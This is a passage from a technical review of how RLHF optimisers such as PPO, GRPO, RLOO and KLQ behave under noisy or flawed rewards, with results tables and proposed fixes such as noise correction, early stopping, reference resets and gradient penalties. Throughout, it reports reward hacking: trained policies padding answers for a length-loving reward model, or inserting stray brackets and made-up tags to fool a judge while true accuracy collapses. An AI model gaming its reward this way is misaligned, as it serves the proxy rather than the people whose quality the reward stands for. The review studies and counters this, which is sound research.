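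Suppose one of two answers truly scores 1 higher than the other. At these three noise levels, the noisy scores rank the two correctly 76%, 59% and 56% of the time. RAFT imitates the answer with the higher noisy score equally strongly whatever its lead, so its net push towards the better answer (the share of right choices minus the share of wrong ones) falls from 1 without noise to 0.52, 0.19 and 0.11. RLOO's advantage for the better answer is its noisy lead, which still averages 1. GRPO in groups of two would behave like RAFT here, because dividing by the standard deviation turns a lead of any size into an advantage of 1.

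This test used the original reward model as the true reward, so any fixed errors in that model counted as quality. The result favours RLOO when each score contains new random noise, but the test did not measure the effect of errors that a learned reward model repeats.

### Correcting for known error rates

If a reward makes errors at known rates, an optimiser can try to compensate. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, replace each observed reward $\tilde r$ of 0 or 1 with

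$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r-\delta_{\mathrm{FP}}}{1-\delta_{\mathrm{FN}}-\delta_{\mathrm{FP}}} = \frac{\tilde r-\delta_{\mathrm{FP}}}{J}.$$

One reward model accepted 2% of wrong maths answers and rejected 39.2% of correct ones, so $J = 1 - 0.02 - 0.392 = 0.588$. After correction for these error rates, an accepted answer earns 1.67 and a rejected one earns −0.03. Correct answers then average 1 and wrong ones 0, as they would with a perfect checker.

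The researchers converted the scores of learned reward models into accept-or-reject verdicts and estimated the verdicts' error rates on a fifth of a set of grade-school maths problems. They created wrong answers for this estimate by altering the numbers in correct ones. They then trained small policies on the remaining problems with Dr. GRPO and measured the policies' true accuracy.

| Policy | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Accuracy without correction | Accuracy with correction |
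|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0.6 billion | 21.6% | 32.4% | 72.6% | 74.9% |
| Qwen, 0.6 billion | 2.0% | 39.2% | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| Llama, 1 billion | 21.6% | 32.4% | 64.0% | 68.5% |
| Llama, 1 billion | 2.0% | 39.2% | 52.5% | 59.2% |

The largest gain was 6.7 points. On programming problems, where the reward model accepted 53% of wrong programs, the gains were 1.5 and 0.1 points.

The correction only rescales the advantages. Subtracting the group mean cancels the shift by $\delta_{\mathrm{FP}}$, which leaves every advantage multiplied by $1/J$, or 1.70 in the example above. With Adam, this is nearly the same as keeping the original advantages and cutting the KL penalty to 59% of its strength. Random errors weaken the reward relative to the penalty, so restoring the balance makes sense. But the main comparisons include no uncorrected run with a weaker penalty, which might have done just as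 well. Since all accepted answers get the same corrected reward, a wrong answer that always passes still gets as much reward as a correct one.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the correction. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore replace the standard deviation with an estimate of what it would be if the rewards had no errors, which raised accuracy by 2.7 and 2.8 points with the two reward models. They also tested the corrected reward with the ordinary division. Their algebra implies that this should match uncorrected GRPO, but with one reward model it scored 72.8%, while uncorrected GRPO scored 76.5%. They interpret the drop as evidence that the correction needs both parts. It looks more like ordinary variation between runs, and if so, a gain of 2.7 points is within the noise.

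*Checking the Checkers* reports that these experiments left out clipping, PPO's limit on each update, and that restoring it in a short test raised the uncorrected baseline by about 6 points.

Shen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Think-Answer Mismatch in LLM Reasoning Through Noise-Aware Advantage Reweighting*, give less weight to groups in which a few flipped rewards could explain the whole result. If a fraction $p$ of rewards flip at random and a share $\bar r$ of the group appears correct, the true share is about $t=(\bar r-p)/(1-2p)$, kept between 0 and 1. Their method multiplies GRPO's advantages by

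$$w = (1-2p)\sqrt{\frac{t(1-t)}{\bar r(1-\bar r)}}.$$

With $p=0.15$, a group of eight answers gets a weight of 0.70 if four appear correct, 0.57 if two do, and zero if only one does. When Shen and colleagues flipped 20% of rewards at random on maths problems, standard GRPO learned nothing in the first 100 steps, while the reweighted version kept improving in true accuracy. However, a rare real success on a hard problem also gets a weight of zero.

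### Critics and group baselines under a flawed reward

In *VRPO*, Zhu, Dou and colleagues (2025) compared critics and group baselines under reward errors that repeat. For maths, they had a model answer each problem five times and used the majority answer as the label if at least three answers agreed. A wrong label repeats the same error each time the problem is used, and it rewards an answer that the policy already prefers. The table shows their accuracies averaged over four maths tests with correct labels.

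| Method | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Qwen3, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 37.4% | 58.4% |
| GRPO | 23.3% | 59.3% |
| REINFORCE++ | 30.5% | 61.3% |
| PPO | 33.9% | 58.4% |
| Dr. GRPO | 39.6% | 61.6% |
| VRPO | 41.3% | 63.9% |

PPO's ordinary critic gave no consistent benefit. PPO did better than GRPO with the weaker model and worse with the stronger one, and Dr. GRPO beat it with both. The gap between GRPO and Dr. GRPO on the weaker model fits the idea that dividing by the spread of rewards amplifies errors. But Dr. GRPO also drops GRPO's adjustment for answer length, so the division may not be the only cause.

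Zhu, Dou and colleagues also trained a customer-service assistant against a learned reward model, and had GPT-4o converse with each policy and rate it. The average rating fell from 85.9% to 40.1% under PPO and to 36.2% under GRPO, while both policies' answers became much longer. Neither PPO's critic nor GRPO's group baseline kept the policy from exploiting the reward model's preference for length. The experiment didn't include a run without a baseline, so it can't show whether these baselines made the exploitation worse.

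VRPO ended at 83.8% with stable answer lengths. It uses PPO with a critic that must compress its input, which makes irrelevant features harder to learn, and it adds training signals from a frozen language model. These changes do more than reduce variance. A critic can systematically counteract a fixed reward error only when $\lambda$ is below 1, because its predictions then bias the update. This bias can help if the critic is less wrong than the reward model, but an ordinary critic learns to predict the flawed reward, including its errors.

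### Two optimisers on the same reward–KL curve

Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, compared PPO with a method that uses no policy gradient. The method, KLQ, predicts the final reward, less the remaining KL penalty, after each token $y_t$:

$$Q_\theta(s_t,y_t) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)} + V_\theta(s_t).$$

Training reduces the squared error of this prediction, which also changes the policy because the policy is part of the formula. Brown and colleagues prove that the updates match those of a modified PPO.

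They trained 1-billion-parameter Pythia models on TL;DR and HH with several strengths of the KL penalty. At the end of training, both methods reached nearly the same learned reward at a given KL distance, but GPT-4o mini preferred KLQ's answers at every penalty strength on both tasks.

If the judge's preference is real, two optimisers can match in proxy reward and KL distance and still differ in quality. But the evidence is thin. The judge saw only 32 prompts per task, so each win rate has a standard error of about 9 points. The same prompts were used at every penalty strength, so agreement between settings is not independent confirmation. Brown and colleagues used no gold model and did not track quality during training. They also saw signs that a critic's intermediate predictions helped KLQ when it sampled one answer per prompt, whereas Ahmadian and colleagues found the opposite for PPO.

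### How much damage wrong labels do

Researchers in this field disagree most sharply about training on wrong reference answers. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) reported that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model improved by 21.4 points on the MATH-500 test when its answers were rewarded at random, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. Training on labels that were supposedly all wrong came within about 5% of training on correct ones. Models from other families gained little or got worse.

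Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, argue that many of those supposedly wrong labels were correct. The labels were answers from the Qwen model that an automatic checker had rejected. In a sample of 20, Zhu and Kang found 8 that were correct, because the problem had several valid answers or the checker failed to recognise an equivalent form. They had GPT-5 Pro list the valid answers to every problem, compared the labels with these lists, and used a GPT-5 judge to catch matches that the comparison missed. Removing the matches cut the data by 16.4%, to 12,769 problems. They inspected a final sample of 100 by hand and found no errors by the judge.

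They then trained the same Qwen model with GRPO and measured true accuracy. With only wrong labels, it scored 9.0 points lower than with correct labels on MATH-500, 10.0 lower on AIME problems and 8.5 lower on AMC problems. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. During training, the model earned 149% more reward on the wrong labels than on the correct ones, because the wrong labels were mistakes it already tended to make.

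Zhu and Kang tried five alternatives to GRPO, including Dr. GRPO, with half the labels wrong, and none helped. All five scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO with clean labels. One of them corrects for known error rates, as El Mansouri and colleagues do, and it failed even with the true rates. All five change only how the optimiser handles rewards, so a wrong label remains a constant error.

The damage also appeared with natural errors. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from a dataset for turning questions into database queries and corrected 372 of them. Five models of 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original examples than on the corrected ones.

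No direct reply to Zhu and Kang's paper has turned up. The closest is from Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), whose *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* discusses that paper but tests a different kind of error. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on short Python problems and randomly flipped unit test results, drawing new flips each time a problem came up so that no error persisted. When they flipped all the results for a group of answers together, true validation reward stayed within 1 point of clean training at flip rates up to 20% and was about 2 points lower at 30%. At 20%, the confidence interval for the difference ran from −2.9 to +1.8 points.

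Flipping every reward in a group only reverses the group's advantages, so when 20% of groups are flipped, the policy still gets 60% of the clean signal on average (80% minus 20%). Errors on individual answers did more harm at the same rate.

| What flips, at a rate of 10% | Final validation reward |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.884 |
| All results for the whole group | 0.883 |
| One test's results for the whole group | 0.881 |
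| All results for an individual answer | 0.863 |
| Individual test results | 0.852 |

Some of these settings had only two runs, but the pattern is what one would expect, because GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within each group. If all eight answers in a group are correct, flipping all their rewards together leaves the rewards equal and produces no update. Flipping each reward independently creates a false difference 57% of the time, and dividing by the spread turns that difference into a full-sized update.

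Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with language-model judges, which can make the same error repeatedly. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's true reward peaked at 0.871, close to the 0.900 from clean training. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 after 39 steps and then fell to 0.652, while the judge's scores kept rising. They describe this decline as consistent with overoptimisation, though they did only one run with each judge.

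*Checking the Checkers* distinguishes random flips, which training tolerates, from wrong labels that follow the model's own mistakes, which it doesn't. This distinction explains much of the disagreement but not all of it. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) also used the model's most common wrong answers as labels, and test performance stayed close to that of clean training in most settings with up to 30% of labels wrong. Qwen models tolerated up to 70% on maths and science problems, while Llama models, and Qwen on graph problems, got worse at 50%. Zhu and Kang's results at low rates are similar. They count a 1.5-point drop in accuracy with 10% of labels wrong as damage, though others might consider that drop small enough to call tolerance.

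Random flips can also be harmful. According to *Checking the Checkers*, a Qwen model reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when the rewards for 40% of questions were flipped, compared with 75.9% without errors, but a Llama model collapsed when 30% were flipped.

*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) calls a wrong label active if the policy can produce it and inactive if it can't. The policy learns the mistake from an active label, but learns nothing from a problem with an inactive one because every answer scores zero. An answer that a learned reward model overrates is like an active label once the policy starts to produce it.

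One of Zhu and Kang's results doesn't fit this distinction neatly. Random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 should be mostly inactive as labels, yet training on them left the model 6.7 to 27.8 points below its starting accuracy. This may be partly because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. In their groups of 16, a lucky guess gets an advantage of 3.9 if it is the only response rewarded.

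### Why none of these comparisons isolates gradient variance

A search found no studies that plot gold reward for PPO, RLOO, REINFORCE and GRPO trained against the same learned reward model. *Agent-R1* (2025) compares PPO, GRPO, RLOO and REINFORCE++ under matched conditions, but on maths problems with a rule-based reward. GRPO and RLOO ended with the highest accuracy, and PPO was less stable. *GRAM-R²* (2025) plots proxy scores that rise while a separate reward model's scores fall, but it varies the reward model and always trains with PPO.

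Even a plot of gold reward for all four methods wouldn't isolate the effect of gradient variance, because the methods differ in other ways. PPO's critic can bias the update, GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards changes how much each prompt counts, and RLOO samples several answers per prompt. Adam also takes larger steps when gradients are less noisy.

A decisive experiment would vary only the sampling noise in the policy update. All the policies would start from the same model and train against the same frozen reward model, fitted to labels from a larger gold model. Every run would draw 64 answers per prompt. The low-noise runs would compute the RLOO update from all 64, and the high-noise runs from a random four. RLOO is unbiased for any group size, so both updates have the same average, but for a given set of prompts the sampling noise has at least 16 times as much variance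 with four answers as with 64.

The optimiser would have to preserve that average, which rules out dividing by the spread, clipping, and using Adam in its usual form. Plain gradient steps would work in principle. If they train the model too poorly, researchers could record Adam's step size for each parameter in a trial run and use those fixed sizes in every run.

The experiment should also vary the kind of reward error. Adding a random number generated from the answer's text creates an error that varies irregularly between answers but stays the same whenever an answer is rescored. Drawing a new number each time an answer is scored creates fresh noise of the same size, and a bonus for length creates a smooth bias. If gradient noise protects a policy by moving it off narrow peaks in the proxy reward, it should help most against the irregular fixed error and hardly at all against the length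 bonus.

Each run would continue well past its peak gold score, with proxy score, gold score, KL distance and answer length measured on held-out prompts. If variance reduction changes only the speed of learning, the low-noise and high-noise runs will have the same peak gold score and the same gold score at any given proxy score, but reach them after different numbers of steps. A lower peak gold score in the low-noise runs would show that gradient noise had protected true quality. Using only equal KL distance would bias the comparison against the noisy runs, since random changes to the policy also add KL distance.

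Single runs would not settle the question, because El Mansouri and colleagues saw differences of several points between two versions of GRPO that should have been identical. If the effect is as large as the standard deviation between runs, detecting it with 80% probability takes about 16 runs at each noise level.

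## Whether slower or shorter training protects true quality

Slow learning near the highest proxy scores might protect a policy from reward errors, whether or not gradient noise does. This assumes that the last gains in proxy reward are mostly error, that updates shrink as the policy approaches the highest scores, and that training ends before the small updates add up. If all three hold, a policy that slows down near the top should finish with better answers than one that keeps learning at the same speed.

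### How much of the last gain is error

The most direct evidence that very high scores are unreliable comes from Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with PPO on chat prompts. For each answer, they used the Bradley–Terry formula to convert the proxy score into a predicted probability of beating an answer from the starting policy. These predictions tracked the verdicts of a separate judge model, DeepSeek-V3, up to a probability of about 0.8 (a score lead of 1.39), but the relationship weakened above that.

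However, a score can lose accuracy without true quality falling. Fu and colleagues also trained four base models on assistant conversations, with GPT-5-nano as the judge. Under ordinary PPO, the small Gemma model's proxy reward kept rising after about 10,000 steps while its win rate fell, and a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model's win rate dropped to zero. But a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model kept improving on both measures, and under GRPO its win rate reached about 84%. Its late gains in proxy reward were at least partly real, so the premise holds only for some combinations of policy and reward model.

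### Whether updates shrink near the top

With plain advantages, updates shrink when a policy's answers to a prompt get similar rewards. Dividing the advantages by the spread of the rewards largely removes this slowdown. Even without that division, the slowdown can be temporary. In the earlier three-answer example, the policy first settles on B (proxy reward 0.8, true reward 1) and then drifts to C (proxy reward 1, true reward 0.2). Once A has disappeared, C's probability grows almost eight times as fast at 50% as at 10%.

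Ackermann and colleagues report growing updates in a real run in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on grade-school maths problems, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model judging the answers. The policy learned to add stray brackets and made-up tags that fooled the judge. True accuracy peaked early and then collapsed while the judge's scores rose sharply, and the gradient grew as the exploitation began. Answers that use a newly discovered trick score well above the policy's other answers, which raises reward variance and would explain the larger updates.

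Training can also slow down before the policy reaches the highest-scoring answers. Shang and colleagues point out that a reward error can cause such a stall. If the reward model overrates a poor answer that the policy already gives often, the policy can settle on that answer for a long time, even when the best answer scores higher. Stopping during the stall would leave the policy with the poor answer, whereas further training on the same flawed reward could eventually lead it to the best one.

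### A reward that levels off by design

Fu and colleagues made the slowdown deliberate. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), replaces the proxy score $r$ with

$$r_{\mathrm{PAR}} = \sigma(r - r_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $r_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the score of an answer from the starting policy. When the two answers score the same, a small increase in $r$ raises the new reward by a quarter as much. At a lead of 4, it raises the new reward by only 1.8% as much, so the policy has little left to gain.

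After one pass through the chat prompts, the policy trained with ordinary PPO had a length-adjusted win rate of 0.1% against the starting policy, compared with 70.8% for the policy trained with PAR. PAR's win rate also stayed high during a second pass. But Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR did little to raise the win rate of the best checkpoint. Its main benefit was a longer period in which stopping training would give a good policy.

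A method that only slowed training would also lengthen that period and leave the peak unchanged, but PAR does more than that. Fu and colleagues' PPO code divides advantages by their spread over a batch, so the updates as a whole can't shrink to nothing. PAR instead shifts weight from answers that score far above the starting policy's to answers that score close to them.

The benefit was smaller under GRPO. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model's win rate fell from about 68% to 52% with ordinary scores, and PAR limited the decline to a final win rate near 62%. Fu and colleagues think PAR helps PPO more because it stabilises the critic, which GRPO doesn't have. GRPO's own scaling may also reduce the benefit. For example, two answers with leads of 4 and 5 get PAR rewards of 0.982 and 0.993, but in a group of two, GRPO gives them the same advantages as it would with ordinary scores.

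Fu and colleagues also describe PAR as variance reduction, because it limits the variance of the return, the discounted sum of rewards that the critic learns to predict. Their theorem bounds this variance by $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. They used $\gamma=0.999$, which makes the bound a million, too loose to explain why training became more stable. It is simpler and more useful to note that any reward between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 0.25. Unlike a baseline, PAR changes the reward and therefore the expected update.

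### Slower along the same path

Slower learning protects a policy only if training would otherwise go on too long, and people who respond to it by training for longer lose the protection. With exact gradients and very small steps, halving the learning rate makes the policy follow the same path at half the speed. In the three-answer example, true reward at full speed peaks at time 18 and is well below its peak by time 42. A half-speed run that ends at time 42 is only just past the peak, so it does much better. But if both runs end at time 10, the half-speed policy has a true reward of about 0.65, compared with 0.76 at full speed.

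Real training takes finite steps, and their size can change where the parameters end up. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, worked this out for ordinary gradient descent on a loss $E$ with learning rate $h$. Following the slope continuously for a time $h$ moves the parameters by

$$-h\nabla E + \frac{h^2}{2}\nabla^2E\,\nabla E + \dots,$$

where $\nabla^2E$ is the matrix of second derivatives. A single gradient step includes only the first term. The second term equals $\frac{h^2}{4}\nabla\|\nabla E\|^2$, and leaving it out has nearly the same effect as following the continuous path for a slightly different loss,

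$$\tilde E = E + \frac{h}{4}\|\nabla E\|^2.$$

Larger steps therefore add a stronger penalty on steep slopes. Barrett and Dherin illustrate this with a two-parameter model in which every setting along a curve fits the data perfectly. From the same starting point, training with small learning rates followed the continuous path to one point on the curve, while training with larger ones took a longer route to a flatter point.

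Noise can have a similar effect. For supervised training with random label errors, *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (2021) gives the strength of the pull towards flat solutions as $\eta\sigma^2/B$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\sigma^2$ the variance of the label noise and $B$ the batch size. Halving the learning rate while doubling the batch size cuts the pull to a quarter.

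Both results concern supervised learning with plain gradient steps, so their formulas don't give the size of the effect for a language model trained with Adam. But they show how slower training could lower true quality. If reward models are more accurate at flat maxima, smaller steps and less noisy gradients weaken the pull towards the safer answers.

### Overfitting to 1,460 maths problems

In *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) compared faster and slower ways of fitting a small set of problems. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 1,460 maths problems that it could already solve, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Over 1,500 rounds the model wrote about a thousand answers to each problem, so a sound method should fit the set almost perfectly. To detect overfitting, they tracked accuracy on the 2025 AIME, a maths competition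 whose problems were not in the training set.

Many versions of PPO normalise the advantages over each batch, which amplifies the estimation error that remains once a model solves nearly every problem. In experiments that changed one part of the algorithm at a time, removing this normalisation left the training reward similar and improved performance on the held-out problems.

Qi and colleagues also varied $\lambda$, which controls how much the advantages rely on the critic's intermediate predictions. With $\lambda=0.99$, the model fitted the training problems fastest, but its held-out accuracy peaked early and then fell sharply. With $\lambda=1$, the model learned more slowly, and its held-out accuracy did not fall in this way.

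The difference in speed can't fully explain this result, because changing $\lambda$ also changes the expected update. In a 1,000-token answer with a $\lambda$ of 0.99, the actual reward enters the first token's advantage only through the last prediction error, which has a weight of about 0.00004. The rest of the advantage comes from the critic, including its errors. Qi and colleagues got the best balance with a $\lambda$ that rises with the length of the answer, which keeps the last error's weight near 0.08.

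Another of their experiments comes closer to isolating the effect of speed. They gave the critic, but not the policy, the reference answers, and the critic's predictions became more accurate. The policy learned faster, and its held-out accuracy rose sooner but also began to fall sooner. This is what one would expect if the policy went through much the same changes in less time.

All of this is overfitting to the training prompts. The rewards came from checkable answers, not a learned reward model, so the experiment can't show whether slower training limits how much a model exploits a flawed reward. Slower training also mattered less with more data. On about 40,300 problems, removing normalisation helped only modestly, and showing the critic the reference answers made training faster and improved held-out accuracy.

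### A stopping rule with a guarantee

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derive a rule that stops training before true reward can start to fall. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. The policy's expected reward is the sum of each frequency times the corresponding reward. The proxy and true rewards therefore each define a direction in the space of frequencies, and the angle $\theta$ between them measures how much they disagree. When $\theta$ is zero, the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. For a single prompt, $\cos\theta$ is the correlation between proxy and true reward across all possible answers, weighted equally.

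Suppose training always moves in the direction that raises the proxy reward fastest. At first it can move exactly in the proxy's direction, which also raises the true reward if the angle $\theta$ between the two rewards is below 90°. Eventually some action's frequency reaches zero and can't fall further, so the path bends. After each bend, the proxy reward rises less per unit of distance, and the true reward may begin to fall.

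The rule follows from the angles. If the path makes an angle $\varphi$ with the proxy's direction, the proxy reward rises by $\|R\|\cos\varphi$ per unit of distance, where $\|R\|$ is the fastest possible rate. The true reward's direction may lie up to $\theta$ further from the path, and true reward falls if the two angles add up to more than 90°. Training is therefore safe as long as

$$\frac{\text{gain in proxy reward}}{\text{distance moved}} \;\ge\; \|R\|\sin\theta.$$

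With a correlation of 0.9, $\sin\theta$ is 0.44, so training has to stop once the proxy reward rises at less than 44% of its fastest rate. The guarantee covers every true reward within the angle $\theta$ of the proxy. If the rate of gain only decreases along the path, no other stopping point on the path has a better worst case.

The rule is based on how much proxy reward a policy gains for a given change in behaviour, not per training step. A policy may learn slowly because it rarely samples a good answer, yet still gain a lot of proxy reward for a small change in behaviour.

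In the three-answer example, the correlation is exactly 0.5, so $\theta$ is 60° and the threshold is 0.65. From starting probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the steepest path leads to an even split between B and C and raises true reward from 0.32 to 0.60. Moving from B to C would then raise the proxy reward by only 0.14 per unit of distance, so the rule stops training before true reward can fall. Policy-gradient training takes a different path, on which the proxy reward initially rises by 0.64 per unit of distance. This is just below the threshold, so the rule would stop training immediately, even though true reward would have risen to 0.80 if training had continued.

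Karwowski and colleagues tested the early-stopping rule in small simulated environments, such as grids and random networks with up to a few hundred states. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of about 30,400 cases without the rule. The rule prevented all of these falls, but stopping early reduced true reward by between 10% and 44% on average, depending on the type of environment. They recommend the rule mainly for cases where avoiding a fall is essential.

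The rule requires an upper limit on the angle and a measurement of how far the policy has moved. If the assumed limit is too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and if it is too high, training stops earlier than necessary. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expert judgements and the frequencies from samples. That would be very hard for a language model. The frequencies would cover every possible next token after every possible opening, and the angle would give gibberish as much weight as sensible answers.

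### Stopping signals for language models

Simpler signals can work for language models. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) used a statistical detector of reward hacking to decide when to stop training a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The resulting policy had a higher win rate than policies trained without early stopping, whether or not those used a KL penalty.

*EvalStop* (2026) compares stopping rules for a shared training service, using simulated runs. Stopping a run when its scores on separate evaluations got worse was correct 98% of the time and interrupted only 1.5% of healthy runs. Stopping every run at a fixed point interrupted far too many healthy runs, and waiting for the training loss to level off caught only half as many bad runs as the evaluation-based rule.

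Fu and colleagues suggest stopping when the PAR reward levels off, because win rates were still high at that point and collecting the reward curve takes no extra work. In several of their runs with ordinary proxy scores, the score was still rising as the win rate fell, so waiting for it to level off would have meant stopping too late.

Even perfectly timed stopping can only recover the best policy that a training run passes through. Finding a better one requires either a better reward model or a run that takes a different path. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) states that reducing optimisation pressure does not fix an unreliable reward.

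### Why flat maxima might have more accurate rewards

Ackermann and colleagues try to steer the policy towards answers that the reward model scores accurately. They argue that a policy at a flat maximum rarely gives two similar answers that receive very different scores. Such a difference is a sign that at least one of the scores is wrong.

To prove that such pairs are rare, they treat answers as points in a continuous space, scattered around the policy's average answer by normal noise of a fixed size. Suppose that shifting every answer by a distance of up to $D$ lowers the average proxy reward by at most $\hat L$, and that the slope of the proxy reward changes at a rate of at most $\kappa$. The slope at the average answer is then at most

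$$G = \frac{\hat L}{D} + \frac{\kappa D}{2} + \kappa z,$$

where $z$ is the average size of the noise. Two answers within a distance $\delta$ can differ in score by more than $K$ only if at least one of them is further from the average answer than

$$\frac{1}{\kappa}\left(\frac{K}{\delta}-G\right).$$

With $D=1$, $\kappa=0.2$, $z=0.5$ and a drop $\hat L$ of 0.1, $G$ is 0.3. Then no two answers within 3.5 units of the average can differ in score by more than their distance allows at $K/\delta=1$. If the maximum is sharper and the drop is 1, $G$ rises to 1.2 and the formula gives no guarantee.

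The argument treats text as continuous. It also assumes that true reward varies smoothly between similar answers, but changing one digit can make a correct solution wrong.

### Resetting the reference policy

Ackermann and colleagues first looked for flat maxima by resetting the KL penalty's reference policy every 200 steps. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) had already used such resets in long training runs, but to fix a slowdown in learning. As a policy moves away from its reference, the KL term can come to dominate the objective, and the updates shrink. Resetting the reference lets learning continue.

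If that were the only benefit, a weaker penalty should work just as well. Each round of training with penalty strength $\beta$ multiplies an answer's probability by a factor proportional to $\exp(r_\phi/\beta)$. After $k$ rounds that converge fully, the policy is

$$\pi_k(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r_\phi(x,y)}{\beta/k}\Big),$$

the same as after a single round with strength $\beta/k$. Five rounds at 0.3 should therefore match one long run at 0.06.

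Ackermann and colleagues tested this on summaries with the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and an 8-billion-parameter gold model. After 1,200 steps, the two policies had similar proxy rewards, but the one trained with resets had a much higher gold reward. A difference in speed can't explain the gap in gold reward, because two policies following the same path at different speeds would have the same gold reward whenever their proxy rewards were equal.

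The table shows how often the gold model preferred each policy's summary to the reference summary.

| Model | Before reinforcement learning | GRPO with a fixed KL reference | GRPO with resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

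With resets, the smallest Pythia model beat a model almost three times its size trained without them. The strongest model gained nothing from resets, perhaps because it had less room to improve. Resets also made little difference to DPO, possibly because, as Ackermann and colleagues suggest, DPO has no separate reward model whose sharp peaks the policy could exploit.

These gains go beyond what Gao and colleagues found in 2022, when a KL penalty with a fixed reference had much the same effect on the gold score as early stopping.

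### Penalising the gradient directly

Resets need many training steps, so Ackermann and colleagues also tried adding the penalty to the objective:

$$J(\theta)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\|\nabla_\theta J(\theta)\|^2,$$

where $J$ is the average proxy reward and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. (The implicit penalty that Barrett and Dherin found has the same form.)

The experiments tested the method on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preferences for training the reward model and later compared the policies' answers with reference answers. The strength of each method was tuned separately and every run was stopped early, using the win rate on the training prompts.

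| Method | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient penalty | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

With early stopping but no penalty, the two smaller policies barely improved on the starting policy. The largest gained 18 points, but the gradient penalty added another 15 under the same stopping procedure. Part of that extra gain may come from tuning, since the gradient penalty runs also used a higher learning rate than the other methods.

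The gradient penalty did not work by slowing training down. Ackermann and colleagues repeated the whole process, including reward model training, three times for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Runs with the gradient penalty reached their stopping point in 9 to 22 minutes, compared with 20 to 41 minutes for runs with the KL penalty. The gradient penalty was faster each time, and its results were better by 1.6 to 3.2 points. Resets did slightly better than the gradient penalty in the repetition with the most accurate reward model, where the policy had fewer errors to exploit.

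### Training past the plateau

In the runs with resets, the gradient and the reward model's loss on the policy's current answers fell substantially only after the proxy reward had levelled off. The reward model was frozen, so its loss fell because the policy had moved to answers that the reward model scored more accurately.

With the total held at 1,500 steps, longer intervals between resets also gave a higher gold reward at the same KL distance. Ackermann and colleagues used intervals of 200 steps for most experiments because 400 required too much compute. In a separate test on summaries, a strong gradient penalty brought the reward model's loss below its value at the start of training, even though the policy had moved away from the answers people would have labelled.

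These results are evidence against slow learning or early stopping as a general remedy. If the small updates after a plateau mostly added error, longer intervals between resets should have made the policy worse, but they did not. Stopping these runs when the proxy reward levelled off would have prevented the later improvement, and a lower learning rate would have delayed it.

The evidence comes mainly from one small model on one task. Flatness may not be the cause, because the KL penalty stayed on throughout and may keep undoing changes that earn no reward once the proxy reward has levelled off. More training also does not always help. On the judged maths problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's true accuracy fell from 37.5% before training to 1.9% after training without a penalty. It rose to 55.5% with a KL penalty and to 67.8% with the gradient penalty.

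## Reducing the error in the reward model

Baselines and bigger batches don't correct the reward model's fixed errors. Some of these errors arise by chance because the reward model learned from a limited sample of comparisons, and fitting it with less variance reduces them. Iterative Data Smoothing does this for answers that labellers rarely compared.

### A baseline for preference data

Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, apply the idea of a baseline to the preference data. They call their method variance-reduced preference optimisation. (The critic-based method of Zhu, Dou and colleagues has the same abbreviation, VRPO, but is unrelated.)

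They first fit an auxiliary preference model, $p_\eta$, to the comparisons. It is more flexible than the reward model. For example, it can represent circular preferences, where people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no set of scores can do. The reward model then minimises

$$\tilde{\mathcal L}(\phi)=\mathbb{E}_D\Big[\ell(x,y_1,y_2,z)-\ell_\eta(x,y_1,y_2)+\mathbb{E}_{y_1',y_2'\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\,\ell_\eta(x,y_1',y_2')\Big].$$

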